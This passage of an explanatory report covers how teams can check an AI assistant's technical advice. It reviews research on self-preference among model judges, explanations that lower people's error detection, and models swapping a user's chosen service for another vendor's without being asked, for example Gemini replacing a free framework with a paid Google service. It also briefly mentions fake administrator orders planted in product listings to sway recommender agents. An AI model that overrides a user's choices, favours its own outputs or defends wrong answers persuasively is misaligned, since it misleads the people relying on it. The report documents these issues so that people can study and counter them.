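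In one study, researchers tested 37 openly available models on nine sets of questions. Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checking those of the same family (such as two sizes of Llama 3), and most from checking those of another family. More accurate models were not better at checking themselves, and were more likely to approve wrong answers that they or models of the same family had written.

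Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models already do much of their checking while they answer. Qwen3 used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of its answers, compared with 1–2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, so a second check may repeat the first. Checking by models helped most in mathematics and logic, and would probably help less with a figure that a model recalls, such as an iteration count. The study didn't include the large commercial assistants that most people use.

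### Whether models favour their own answers

A reviewer might show the assistant its own answer alongside an alternative and ask which is better. Research since 2024 has reported that language models acting as judges favour text they wrote themselves, a bias called self-preference. This bias would make the assistant an unreliable judge even when it is shown the better answer.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested a more ordinary explanation. A model that got a question wrong may also be unable to judge answers to it, and so may choose its own wrong answer more or less by chance. They repeated the experiments of four earlier papers and added a comparison in which they replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question.

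The difference was often small. On one set of open-ended requests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave its own inferior answers an average 37.6% probability of being better, compared with about 33% for other models' inferior answers. Only the 4.9-point gap counts as self-preference, and the rest is poor judgment. About half of the earlier results lost their statistical significance under this test, but Google's Gemma 2 model still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points.

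The two explanations call for different remedies. A reviewer can counter self-preference by hiding who wrote each answer or by using another company's model as the judge. If the question is too hard for the model, the reviewer needs an authoritative source. Hiding the author won't help, and neither will another model that is no better at answering the question.

Hiding who wrote an answer still seems sensible, since it takes no effort. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports bias in both directions when an answer is labelled as the judge's own or as another's. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examines self-preference in the evaluation of medical answers, where a wrong verdict could do more harm than in most benchmarks.

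### Reading the assistant's explanation

Asking "Why?" feels more demanding than asking "Are you sure?" because the assistant has to give reasons the reviewer can examine. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested whether such reasons help people find errors.

The researchers recruited 162 adults in the United States through an online platform and divided them into three groups of 54. Each participant judged 15 answers that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about research on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of them were wrong. The researchers had asked the model for "plausible but incorrect answers" and edited them to match the style of the correct ones. For an article about grouse in Scotland, one wrong answer gave the study's location as Alberta,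 Canada.

One group could open the full article, but the other two could not. The second group saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search had picked as the best match for the answer, and the third saw an AI-written explanation of the answer.

| Evidence shown | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Average time per correct judgment | Detection rate (derived) | False alarm rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
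| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 45.8 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 64.7% | 83.1% | 33.0 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 25.4 seconds | 41% | 2% |

The last two columns are calculations from the published averages. Accuracy counts the correct answers that people accepted plus the wrong ones that they rejected. Acceptance counts the same correct answers plus the wrong ones that people accepted. Subtracting one from the other removes the correct answers. If *d* is the detection rate, then

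accuracy − acceptance = 0.3*d* − 0.3(1 − *d*), so *d* = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6.

For the explanation group, that gives 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865) / 0.6 = 0.405, or about 41%. The results are approximate because the 30% is an average, but they agree with the researchers' analysis, which found that participants who saw explanations were significantly worse at recognising wrong answers than either of the other groups.

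#### Why overall accuracy hides the difference

The three groups' overall accuracy differed by only five percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Given 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, people with the full article would accept about 8 wrong answers and reject about 6 correct ones, while people with explanations would accept about 18 wrong answers and reject only 1 correct one. The totals are fairly close, at 14 and 19 mistakes, but the residual error (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) is 11% with the full article and 21% with explanations.

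Most of the answers were correct, so a group could accept nearly all of them and still have high accuracy. Overall accuracy becomes more misleading as errors become rarer. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and each group's detection and false alarm rates had stayed the same, the explanation group would have had the highest accuracy, about 95% compared with 90% for the full article. It would still have missed three out of five errors. A company that compared review tools by accuracy alone would probably choose the explanations, which were also the fastest.

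The participants had little sign that anything was wrong, and all three groups were about equally confident in their judgments. Those who saw explanations trusted the AI system more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the full-article group and 4.3 for the passage group. Accuracy suffered mostly on answers that were lists or summaries. For single facts, such as a location, the type of evidence did not significantly affect accuracy.

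#### How far the result applies

The same model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, wrote both the answers and the explanations. The researchers prompted it to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was false. Occasionally it explained why an answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. They told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, so participants had good reason to mistake a one-sided defence for an independent check.

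The model's explanations might have helped more if it had been instructed to look for mistakes, especially since it had the full article. Participants might also have been more suspicious if they had known that one model wrote everything. The experiment had no group with explanations from a different model, so it can't show how much of the harm came from using the same model and how much from the instruction to justify. But that instruction is realistic, because a developer who asks an assistant "Why 10,000 iterations?" is also asking for a justification.

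The participants were members of the public with no stake in the result, and the task took about 17 minutes. Irons and colleagues say that people who check data for a living may be less inclined to accept such explanations.

#### Better models are not easier to check

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, studied the same question with mathematics problems. They asked 19 undergraduates to judge whether a model's answers to competition problems were right, sometimes from the answer alone and sometimes with the model's reasoning. Half of the 40 answers were wrong. The students judged 83.6% correctly without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. The study is too small to show that the reasoning made students less accurate, but there is no sign that it helped those who could already work on the problems themselves.

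For a larger test, the researchers used three language models in place of human judges, after checking that the models' verdicts agreed moderately well with the students'. They scored explanations by giving equal weight to wrong and correct answers, and equal weight to cases that the judge got wrong and right without the explanation. A judge who accepts everything from a model that is right 90% of the time therefore can't score 90%, as it would on overall accuracy.

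Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to have lower scores, mostly because they scored worse on wrong answers. Training may contribute to this. In one small model, training on people's preferences made errors in school arithmetic harder to detect. Zhu and colleagues suspect that such training makes all of a model's explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers, and so removes clues a judge could have used.

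Simpler language, numbered steps and expressions of doubt didn't consistently improve the scores, partly because the models often couldn't identify which of their answers were wrong. On factual questions, scores rose by 0.03 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 when a stronger model checked each claim in the explanation and the researchers marked the errors in the text. In mathematics, comparing the reasoning with other attempts at the same problem also helped, because inconsistencies showed where there might be an error.

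An explanation is most useful to a reviewer when it contains something the reviewer can test. For example, if the assistant writes that 600,000 iterations should take about a quarter of a second on the team's server, the reviewer can time them. The reviewer can only agree or disagree with a claim that 10,000 iterations "balance security and performance".

### Another product with the same model inside

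A team might check a general chatbot's answer with the assistant in its code editor, without noticing that both products use the same model. The second answer will probably be worded differently because each product gives the model its own instructions, which can make it look like an independent opinion.

Lu and colleagues found only small gains when models checked others in the same family, and two products that use the same model are even more alike than two models in a family. Choosing a product that uses another company's model reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it, as the results for panels of models showed. Vendors often name the model in their documentation, though an update may change which model the product uses.

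The second product may still provide new evidence. If the code editor's assistant searches the documentation of the team's password library and links to the page on hashing, that page is independent of the first answer. But the same model wrote both the first answer and the assistant's summary of the page, so the summary may repeat the earlier figure even if the page doesn't support it. The reviewer should therefore read the page and ignore the summary.

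### Two colleagues and one assistant

Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in the court hearing *Mata*, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca told Judge Castel that he had read it for "flow" and large grammatical errors. He didn't open any of the cited cases, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. Castel found that ChatGPT was the only source of Schwartz's substantive arguments, so LoDuca's signature added no evidence for them.

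A more careful colleague can end up in the same position. Suppose a developer sends the password plan to a second developer for review. The second developer isn't sure about the iteration count, asks the same assistant, gets 10,000 again and approves the plan. Two people now appear to have reached the same conclusion independently, but both got the figure from the assistant.

In a hypothetical batch of 100 recommendations from an AI assistant, 20 are wrong. One reviewer checks the batch against the documentation and catches 15 of the errors. Another asks the same assistant and accepts whatever it confirms. If the assistant repeats its mistake in 16 of the 20 cases, the second reviewer can catch at most 4. Someone reading only the approvals could not tell which reviewer had done the checking.

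Anything the second developer already knew, such as how long password hashing normally takes, is still independent of the assistant, and so is anything they looked up elsewhere. The simplest way to find out whether the figure was checked independently is to ask each developer, "Where did you get 10,000?" If both name the assistant, the team still needs someone to check the figure.

### When the same model can help

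The assistant is a useful tool during review. It can find the relevant page of a long standard in seconds, write a test faster than most programmers, and suggest problems that the reviewer hadn't thought of. In these tasks, the assistant can lead the reviewer to evidence without its own answers being treated as evidence. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) similarly notes that when models correct themselves, feedback from people, software tools or other models helps locate errors that a model may not recognise alone.

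Using a model to check its own advice works only if the reviewer bases the decision on evidence that the model did not write and that would have looked different if the advice were wrong. The reviewer also has to see that evidence directly, because a model can misreport a page or a test result.

**Finding passages.** In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people given three passages worked faster than people given the full article and, by the derived figures, detected errors at least as well. An ordinary keyword search had chosen those passages and copied them exactly, so the result may not carry over to extracts that a language model selects or retypes. The passage group also rejected about one correct answer in six, perhaps because the three paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm it. A reviewer can use the assistant to find the right section, then read it and the surrounding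 text in the original document.

In *Mata*, reading the "opinion" that ChatGPT displayed was not an independent check, because ChatGPT had written the text. The citation ChatGPT gave could have been useful, because anyone who looked it up in the printed law reports would have found a different case there.

**Writing tests.** The password team could ask the assistant to write a program that tests bcrypt's length limit with an overlong password, but the result would come from the login system.

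A test of the iteration count is riskier. If the assistant wrongly treats 10,000 as enough, it may write a test that passes at 10,000 or more, and that test would miss the mistake it was meant to catch. The reviewer should therefore take the pass mark from current guidance. It also helps to run the test once on a setting known to be bad, to confirm that the test can fail.

**Listing what to check.** A reviewer can ask the assistant to split its answer into claims and say where to look up each one, or ask, "What facts about our organisation would change this advice?" The answer to the second question might well include government contracts, which would remind someone on the team of the federal agency. That contract would settle the matter, whatever the assistant had recommended.

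Irons and colleagues mention a related idea, asking a model to argue both for and against a claim. They report that this has shown promise in earlier studies but may reduce excessive trust without eliminating it. The arguments are again most useful for finding things to look up.

The reviewer should write down a few concerns before asking the assistant for a list, because a long list can look complete. If the assistant's list doesn't mention bcrypt's length limit, that is no evidence that the limit doesn't matter. The model may have left it off the list for the same reason it left it out of the advice.

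## Advice that is accurate but biased

The assistant's praise of Corvane's hosted login service could pass every factual check and still mislead the team, because advice can be biased by which options it includes, which criteria it uses and which facts it omits. To see how much the criteria matter, suppose the team accurately scores three options from 0 to 5. Corvane gets 5 for speed of setup, 2 for running cost and 1 for ease of leaving. A rival service gets 4, 3 and 4, and a system the team runs itself gets 1, 4 and 5.

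| Criteria that count | Corvane | Rival service | In-house system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup only | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| All three | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| Running cost and ease of leaving | 3 | 7 | 9 |

Each row has a different winner, so an assistant could make any of the three options look best without saying anything false. Corvane comes last when all three criteria count, but it still wins by default if the answer mentions no other option.

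Even an option that nobody should choose can affect which option a model recommends. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova (2024) studied how adding an irrelevant candidate to a list can change which of the others a model picks.

### Services that models put into code

A programmer asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, to fix a bug in a voice-control program. The program used Dragonfly, an open-source framework that cost the programmer's organisation nothing extra. Gemini rewrote the code to use Google Speech Recognition, a paid service. GPT-3.5 received the same request and only fixed the bug.

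The incident led to a study by Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), *The Invisible Hand*. They chose 30 uses of outside services, such as translation and payment processing, and found at least five services for each. From these they built 17,014 prompts for seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, and collected about 591,000 usable answers. The models wrote new code in one of the six tasks and worked on code that already used a particular service in the other five.

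For new code, the researchers measured how unevenly the models used different providers with the Gini index:

Gini index = Σ(2*i* − *n* − 1)*xᵢ* / (*n* Σ*xᵢ*),

where *n* is the number of providers and *xᵢ* is the number of answers that use provider *i*, counting from the least used to the most used. The index is 0 if the models use all providers equally, and approaches 1 if they nearly always use the same one out of many. For example, if one of ten providers appears in 91 of 100 answers and the others in one each, the index is 0.81. The median in the study was 0.80.

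Google was the most common first choice, partly because it offers services for 28 of the 30 uses. For the 15 uses that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all serve, most models favoured Amazon, followed by Google, and rarely chose Microsoft.

When the prompt contained existing code, the models replaced the user's service in 11,582 answers, or 2.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so most often, in 3.9%. In one case it received a translation program with a missing line and replaced IBM's service with Google's. Most replacements happened when the models were fixing bugs or translating code into Java, and very few when they were adding tests. The researchers didn't run the code, so they couldn't rule out good technical reasons for some of the replacements.

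The researchers also showed examples of replaced services to 50 people with at least two years of research or development experience, and asked whether each answer was an acceptable response to the prompt. In 87% of the votes, participants judged the answer acceptable. When told about the change in the Dragonfly case, 66% of participants called it unnecessary. A line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, which most programming tools can display, would reveal a replaced service in seconds.

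### Languages and libraries

Models also have strong preferences among free tools. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks without naming a library. All eight used the same three libraries most: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. That isn't necessarily a fault, since good solutions can differ and the prompts told the models to use at least one outside library. But the preferences were similar when the researchers varied that instruction.

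The results for programming languages are harder to defend. Twist and colleagues described five projects for which Python is a poor fit, including a trading platform that must react with very little delay, and asked each of eight models for the initial code 100 times. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. For the trading platform, seven of the models mostly used Python. None ever used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors.

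The researchers then asked the same models which languages would be best for these projects. In just 7 of the 40 combinations, the top recommendation matched the language the model had used most. A reviewer who reads a sensible comparison of languages therefore can't assume the assistant's code will follow it.

### Coding agents in 2026

More recent evidence comes from Amplifying, a research firm that sells private benchmarks to makers of developer tools. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compared OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3, with Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6. Both agents answered the same questions about the same five software projects, and two of the differences between them involved products that their developers own:

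| Product | Owner | Codex's first choice | Claude Code's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statsig, for switching software features on and off | OpenAI | 27% of 75 answers | 0% of 75 answers |
| Bun, for running JavaScript programs | Anthropic | 13% of 30 answers | 63% of 30 answers |

Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 28% of its answers but never put it first. Amplifying says that these gaps are only correlations, and there are two reasons for caution about attributing the Bun result to Anthropic's ownership. One question was whether there was "something faster than what we have", which invites a switch from the established Node.js. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* also reports that the training data of Opus 4.6 end in August 2025. Anthropic bought Bun that December, so the model can't have learned about the purchase from those data.

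The same July 2026 report found that Claude Fable 5 had the opposite slant from the Corvane advice. Fable 5 wrote its own code instead of choosing a product in 21.4% of cases, compared with 11% for the older Sonnet 4.5. For login systems, Fable 5 did so in 64% of cases. In one answer, it wrote that Supabase, a hosted service, "needs an account and API keys only you can create". That is an obstacle for the agent, but a team could probably open an account in a few minutes. Amplifying considers home-made code fine for temporary data storage but "worth a second look" for logins.

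Other experiments give less direct evidence. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models given word-association tasks overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives, but that isn't the same as giving bad advice. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tested whether adding phrases such as "Best Seller" or a fake administrator's order to a product listing could sway recommendations. None of these experiments measured answers that an advertiser had paid for.

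### What causes a preference

At least four things could make an assistant favour a product, and each would show up in a different comparison:

| Possible cause | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The product appears often in the training data | How often models choose various products, against how often each appears in the data |
| Feedback training, which rewards answers that people or other models rate highly, favoured it | The same model before and after feedback training |
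| The operator, the company that runs the assistant, promotes it in instructions that users don't see | The same model with and without those instructions |
| The model agrees with the user's own leaning | The same question with opposite leanings, and with none |

How often a service appears in the training data probably explains part of the bias, but not all of it. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that puts Amazon's share of the cloud market at 32% and Microsoft's at 23%. In the models' code for cloud hosting, Amazon's share was over 30%, but Microsoft's was only 2%. Market share is a rough guide to how much code exists for each service, and the companies that train the models don't publish their data, so nobody outside can compare the models' choices with the training data directly.

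Amplifying also compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, whose training data end at the same time. The two models agreed on whether to build or buy in 95% of the questions they shared, but chose the same tool in only 80%, so something other than the age of the data must affect which brand they choose. The cause could be feedback training or other differences in their training data. None of these studies compared a model before and after feedback training, so there is little evidence on whether it affects the choice.

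Hidden instructions can't explain the results of Twist and colleagues, who gave the models none. They might contribute to Amplifying's results, because Codex and Claude Code are finished products that can include such instructions. A tendency to agree with the user explains little in any of these studies, since most of the questions expressed no preference for a tool. When models replaced a service in existing code, they went against the user's choice.

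The remedy for biased advice depends on the cause of the bias. Rewording a leading question helps if the model was agreeing with the user, and switching to a different product that uses the same model helps if the operator's instructions were responsible. Neither helps if the bias comes from the training data.

### When the popular choice is right

A model that recommends the same product every time may be right. More people tend to find bugs in widely used software, and a team can more easily hire someone who knows it. Twist and colleagues also list more reliable code as a benefit of established libraries. The Gini index can't distinguish a bias from a good choice, because it measures departure from equal use even when one service is much better than the others.

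More specific signs suggest that a preference is unjustified:

- **The choice fails a stated requirement.** For speech recognition, DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service in 98.6% of its answers. The prompts asked for open-source services, and Zhang and colleagues describe Google's as proprietary.
- **The model recommends something else when asked directly.** This happened with most of the language choices in the study by Twist and colleagues.
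- **The choice stays the same when the requirements change enough to matter.** By this test, some of Fable 5's choices look reasonable. For email, it mostly used an outside service where the project's hosting couldn't keep a mail connection open, and its own code where the server could send mail itself.
- **The choice depends on the name alone.** In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), well-known brands dominated models' recommendations when the products were otherwise identical. The advantage disappeared as soon as the products differed in quality.

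The last sign should be interpreted carefully, because a brand name can be informative. If two login services have identical feature lists but one has run for ten years without a serious breach, a buyer has good reason to prefer it.

### People who follow biased recommendations

A University of Washington experiment on hiring gives reason to doubt that reviewers will notice a slant after seeing enough recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited people online to choose candidates for 16 jobs, and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of the participants.

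For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were qualified, of whom two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. Separate raters had judged these four candidates' work histories to be of similar quality. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision that included this person. Each remaining decision therefore included either two White candidates and one other, or one White candidate and two others.

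Participants made their first decision without AI and the others with recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had in fact set the recommendations themselves. The "moderate" bias matched the average preferences of three real language models, or reversed them. The "severe" bias recommended every qualified candidate from one group and none from the other. These are the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager:

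| AI recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring White candidates | Probability that a participant chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

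The widely quoted figure of 90% applies only to severe bias and high-status jobs. For low-status jobs, people followed severe bias about 85% of the time. The results for moderate bias may be more worrying, because it was closer to the bias found in real models and people reproduced it almost exactly.

A low opinion of the AI gave limited protection against its bias. In an exploratory analysis of participants who rated its recommendations as poor, severe bias against White candidates still reduced the probability of choosing mostly White candidates for high-status jobs by about 45 percentage points. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

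#### How far hiring resembles technical choice

The qualified candidates in the experiment were about equally good, so no single decision contained a mistake. The bias appeared only when the researchers added up many decisions. The same can happen when a company chooses software. Each project that adopts Corvane may have a reasonable case for it, and nobody notices that no project has considered an alternative.

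But the comparison has limits. Unlike a candidate's race, which is no guide to ability, a vendor's name may be some guide to the quality of its product. Engineers usually have more than four minutes, can read documentation or run a trial, and may have strong opinions of their own about tools. The participants saw only a yes or no beside each résumé, while a chat assistant gives reasons, which could make its advice either easier to challenge or more persuasive. The study in which 87% of votes accepted replaced services is closer to technical work, but it is much smaller. Together, the two results make it likely that engineers also adopt an assistant's bias, but the 90% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often they do.

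### Checks that can expose a slant

Asking an assistant to be fair doesn't seem to work. Zhang and colleagues tested this on prompts that included many known to make models replace the user's service with another. The models did so in about 30% of answers without extra instructions, and in about 44% when told to answer fairly and objectively. Explicitly telling them to keep the user's service reduced the figure to about 10%, but that helps only if the user has already chosen one.

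Before reading the advice, the team writes down what the login service must do and how much each point matters. The list might include FIPS 140 validation, the price for the expected number of users, and a way to export the password hashes if the team later switches services. The team then scores every option against this list. Writing the list first keeps the team from anchoring on the assistant's suggestion. This check misses any criterion nobody thinks of, and it is much less useful if the team asks the same assistant to write the list.

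In *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, Norton (2026) describes an earlier University of Washington study in which researchers changed only the first names on real résumés and compared how three models ranked them. The models favored white men's names over Black men's names in all 27 tests. The bias grew when the researchers cut the résumés down to a name and a job title, which fits the finding that brands matter most when a model has little other information.

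The password team can write neutral descriptions of two services, label one "Corvane" and the other with a rival's name, and ask the model which is better. It can then swap the names and ask again in a new conversation. It should also reverse the order of the descriptions, since models can favour an option because of its position in a list. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* examines this problem in comparisons of CVs. With ten answers to each of the four resulting versions, the team can see whether the model's choice depends on the description, the name or the position.

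This test misses any slant in the descriptions themselves and any good service that the team left out. A model may also identify a famous product from its features. For such products, neutral labels like "Service A" are less confusing than false names, though they don't always hide the product's identity.

Asking a model for the best case for an alternative, such as "Make the strongest case for running the login system ourselves," may bring up costs and risks that the first answer left out. The team should treat the result, like any argument a model writes, as a list of facts to check. This request covers only alternatives the team already knows about, so asking for several options is broader. When Zhang and colleagues asked for five versions of the code with different services, the Gini index fell by 0.10 on average, a modest improvement.

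Comparing many answers can reveal a slant that one answer can't, because every answer has to put some product first. If the team asks the same question twenty times in new conversations and gets Corvane every time, it has found a strong preference, though not necessarily a wrong one. The team can then change a requirement, such as the budget or the number of users, and see whether the recommendation changes. It can also note which products the assistant mentions but never chooses. Fable 5 named the email service SendGrid in 55% of its answers about email and never picked it. Only a comparison with the team's own criteria can show whether that was a mistake.

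### Why several models may share a slant

Asking other companies' models the same question can expose a preference that only one model has, as with Statsig and Bun. It is much less useful against a preference that they all share, for the same reason that their agreement on a fact is weak evidence that it is correct. Twist and colleagues think models choose similar libraries probably because many of them learn from the same public code. As models write more of that code, their preferences could enter the training data of later models.

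Models may also share a bias about AI itself. *BiasLab* (2026) measures a model's bias by asking it questions from opposing sides, and all the models tested preferred AI-assisted hiring. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) reports that models screening résumés can favour candidates who express trust in AI over equally qualified ones. A company that asks several assistants whether to buy an AI product may therefore get the same biased answer from all of them.

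When AI systems share a bias, it can help to look for options without them. The password team could ask the federal agency which login services its other contractors use, or search a government list of validated cryptographic modules for products that no assistant mentioned. Those sources may favour established suppliers too, but they don't depend on what the models learned.

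## Designing a review process and measuring what it misses

How many errors a reviewer catches depends partly on working conditions, such as how much advice arrives, how rare errors are and how hard they are to report. A team can change some of these conditions. It can also measure how many errors still get past its checks, though few seem to do so.

### The effort of reporting an error

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure "according to the AI", and marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers used the first three tables to create a good or bad first impression and measured performance on the other seven,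 four of which had wrong figures.

In the 2025 preprint by Beck and colleagues, half of the participants had to type the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. This group made significantly fewer corrections and accepted more of the wrong figures. But it also rejected fewer correct figures, and its overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). The difference in accuracy disappeared when the analysis accounted for age, attitudes and other characteristics.

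The published averages show roughly how large the second effect must have been. With detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*, accuracy on these seven tables is

accuracy = (4*d* + 3(1 − *f*)) / 7.

If *d* went down and accuracy still went up by two points, *f* must have fallen by at least 7 × 2 / 3, or nearly five points. The typing requirement therefore seems to have made people more reluctant to object to any figure, right or wrong. That could be acceptable where false alarms do serious harm. It probably isn't for a login system, since an unnecessary lookup does much less harm than a missed fault.

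Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the answers and another correct them. On a software team, a reviewer could write "I doubt this number", and the person who asked the assistant would then find the right one.

The researchers offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95, for finishing among the most accurate 10%, but performance barely changed. The bonus may have been too small, or people may already have been trying their best. The first impression made no meaningful difference either, although three tables may be too few to build much trust or distrust.

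Attitudes towards AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with a less favourable view caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall, although they also raised more false alarms. Nobody can assign attitudes at random, so something else about sceptics may explain the difference, such as more careful reading. Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed much like the AI enthusiasts, which suggests that ordinary recruitment brings in reviewers who are inclined to accept what they see.

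American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a consultant's advice to name a different "AI skeptic" each week to look for errors. This takes little effort and is worth trying, but *Bias in the Loop* only weakly supports it, because assigning someone the role for a week may not have the same effect as having a reviewer who is already sceptical.

### Telling reviewers which answers to doubt

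Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether warnings help. They gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. All the physicians had been trained to use AI, as had the 44 in the earlier trial whose scores fell when the advice was flawed.

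The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The other was a rating and a traffic light for the particular recommendation. According to the trial's registration, on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 would each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average would set the colour:

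- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be large or too small to matter much.

The trial can't show which cue produced the benefit, because the treatment group saw both and nobody saw only one. The accuracy figure may have made physicians more careful with every case, the light may have drawn their attention to the bad ones, or the cues may only work together. Separating these effects would take four groups: one with neither cue, one with only the accuracy figure, one with only the light, and one with both.

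Showing an accuracy figure takes one line of text, while a traffic light requires three model calls for every recommendation and fails when the models share the mistake. The planted errors may also have made the light look more reliable than it would be in ordinary use, because the models were rating mistakes that people had introduced. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes, and a green light on a wrong answer could leave the reviewer worse off than no light.

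### Why rare errors get through

Psychologists have studied rare errors mostly through visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This low-prevalence effect also affects trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes.

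One explanation is that people adjust how much evidence they need before they object. If 99 of 100 bags are harmless, "nothing here" is nearly always the right answer, so a faint suspicious shape no longer seems worth stopping for. Psychologists call this a criterion shift. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), examines it.

Boredom may also cause reviewers to miss errors. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often the minds of 60 people wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images. Their paper's title states their conclusion, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If they are right, shorter review sessions might help more than sterner instructions.

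The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce it, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was giving people bursts of frequent targets with feedback on whether they had been right, and it also raised the number of false alarms.

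Someone reviewing technical advice has more time than someone searching an image and can look things up, but has to feel some doubt before doing so. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told American Banker that someone who checks a system every day and never finds anything wrong "will tune out". A program that looks up package names in a registry doesn't have this problem, so a team should automate the lookups that need no judgement and leave the rest to people.

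Adding more reviewers may help less than expected. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that reviewers who all see few errors can become less alert in the same way. They then miss the same items, so a second or third opinion doesn't correct the misses.

### When work arrives faster than people can review it

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

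| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level. The estimated effect of AI itself was smaller, about 1.46 times, after allowing for changes that affected all developers in the same months. Total volume grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

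Quality did not obviously suffer. The merge rate fell only slightly, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) also fell a little. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature. Visibly broken code should have led to more reverts and quick fixes, so He and colleagues reasonably take these results as evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

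These figures can't show that review still works, though. The merge rate depends on the reviewers' own standards, so it can stay flat while both the code and the reviewing get worse. Engineers revert a change only after someone notices a problem. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes in a year, of which 50 are faulty, and its engineers notice and revert 20. The next year it merges 2,000, of which 200 are faulty, and busier engineers revert 40. The revert rate is 2% in both years, but over the two years the total number of faults left in the code grows from 30 to 190. A password system that uses only 10,000 PBKDF2 iterations wouldn't raise the revert rate, because it works normally until someone steals the database.

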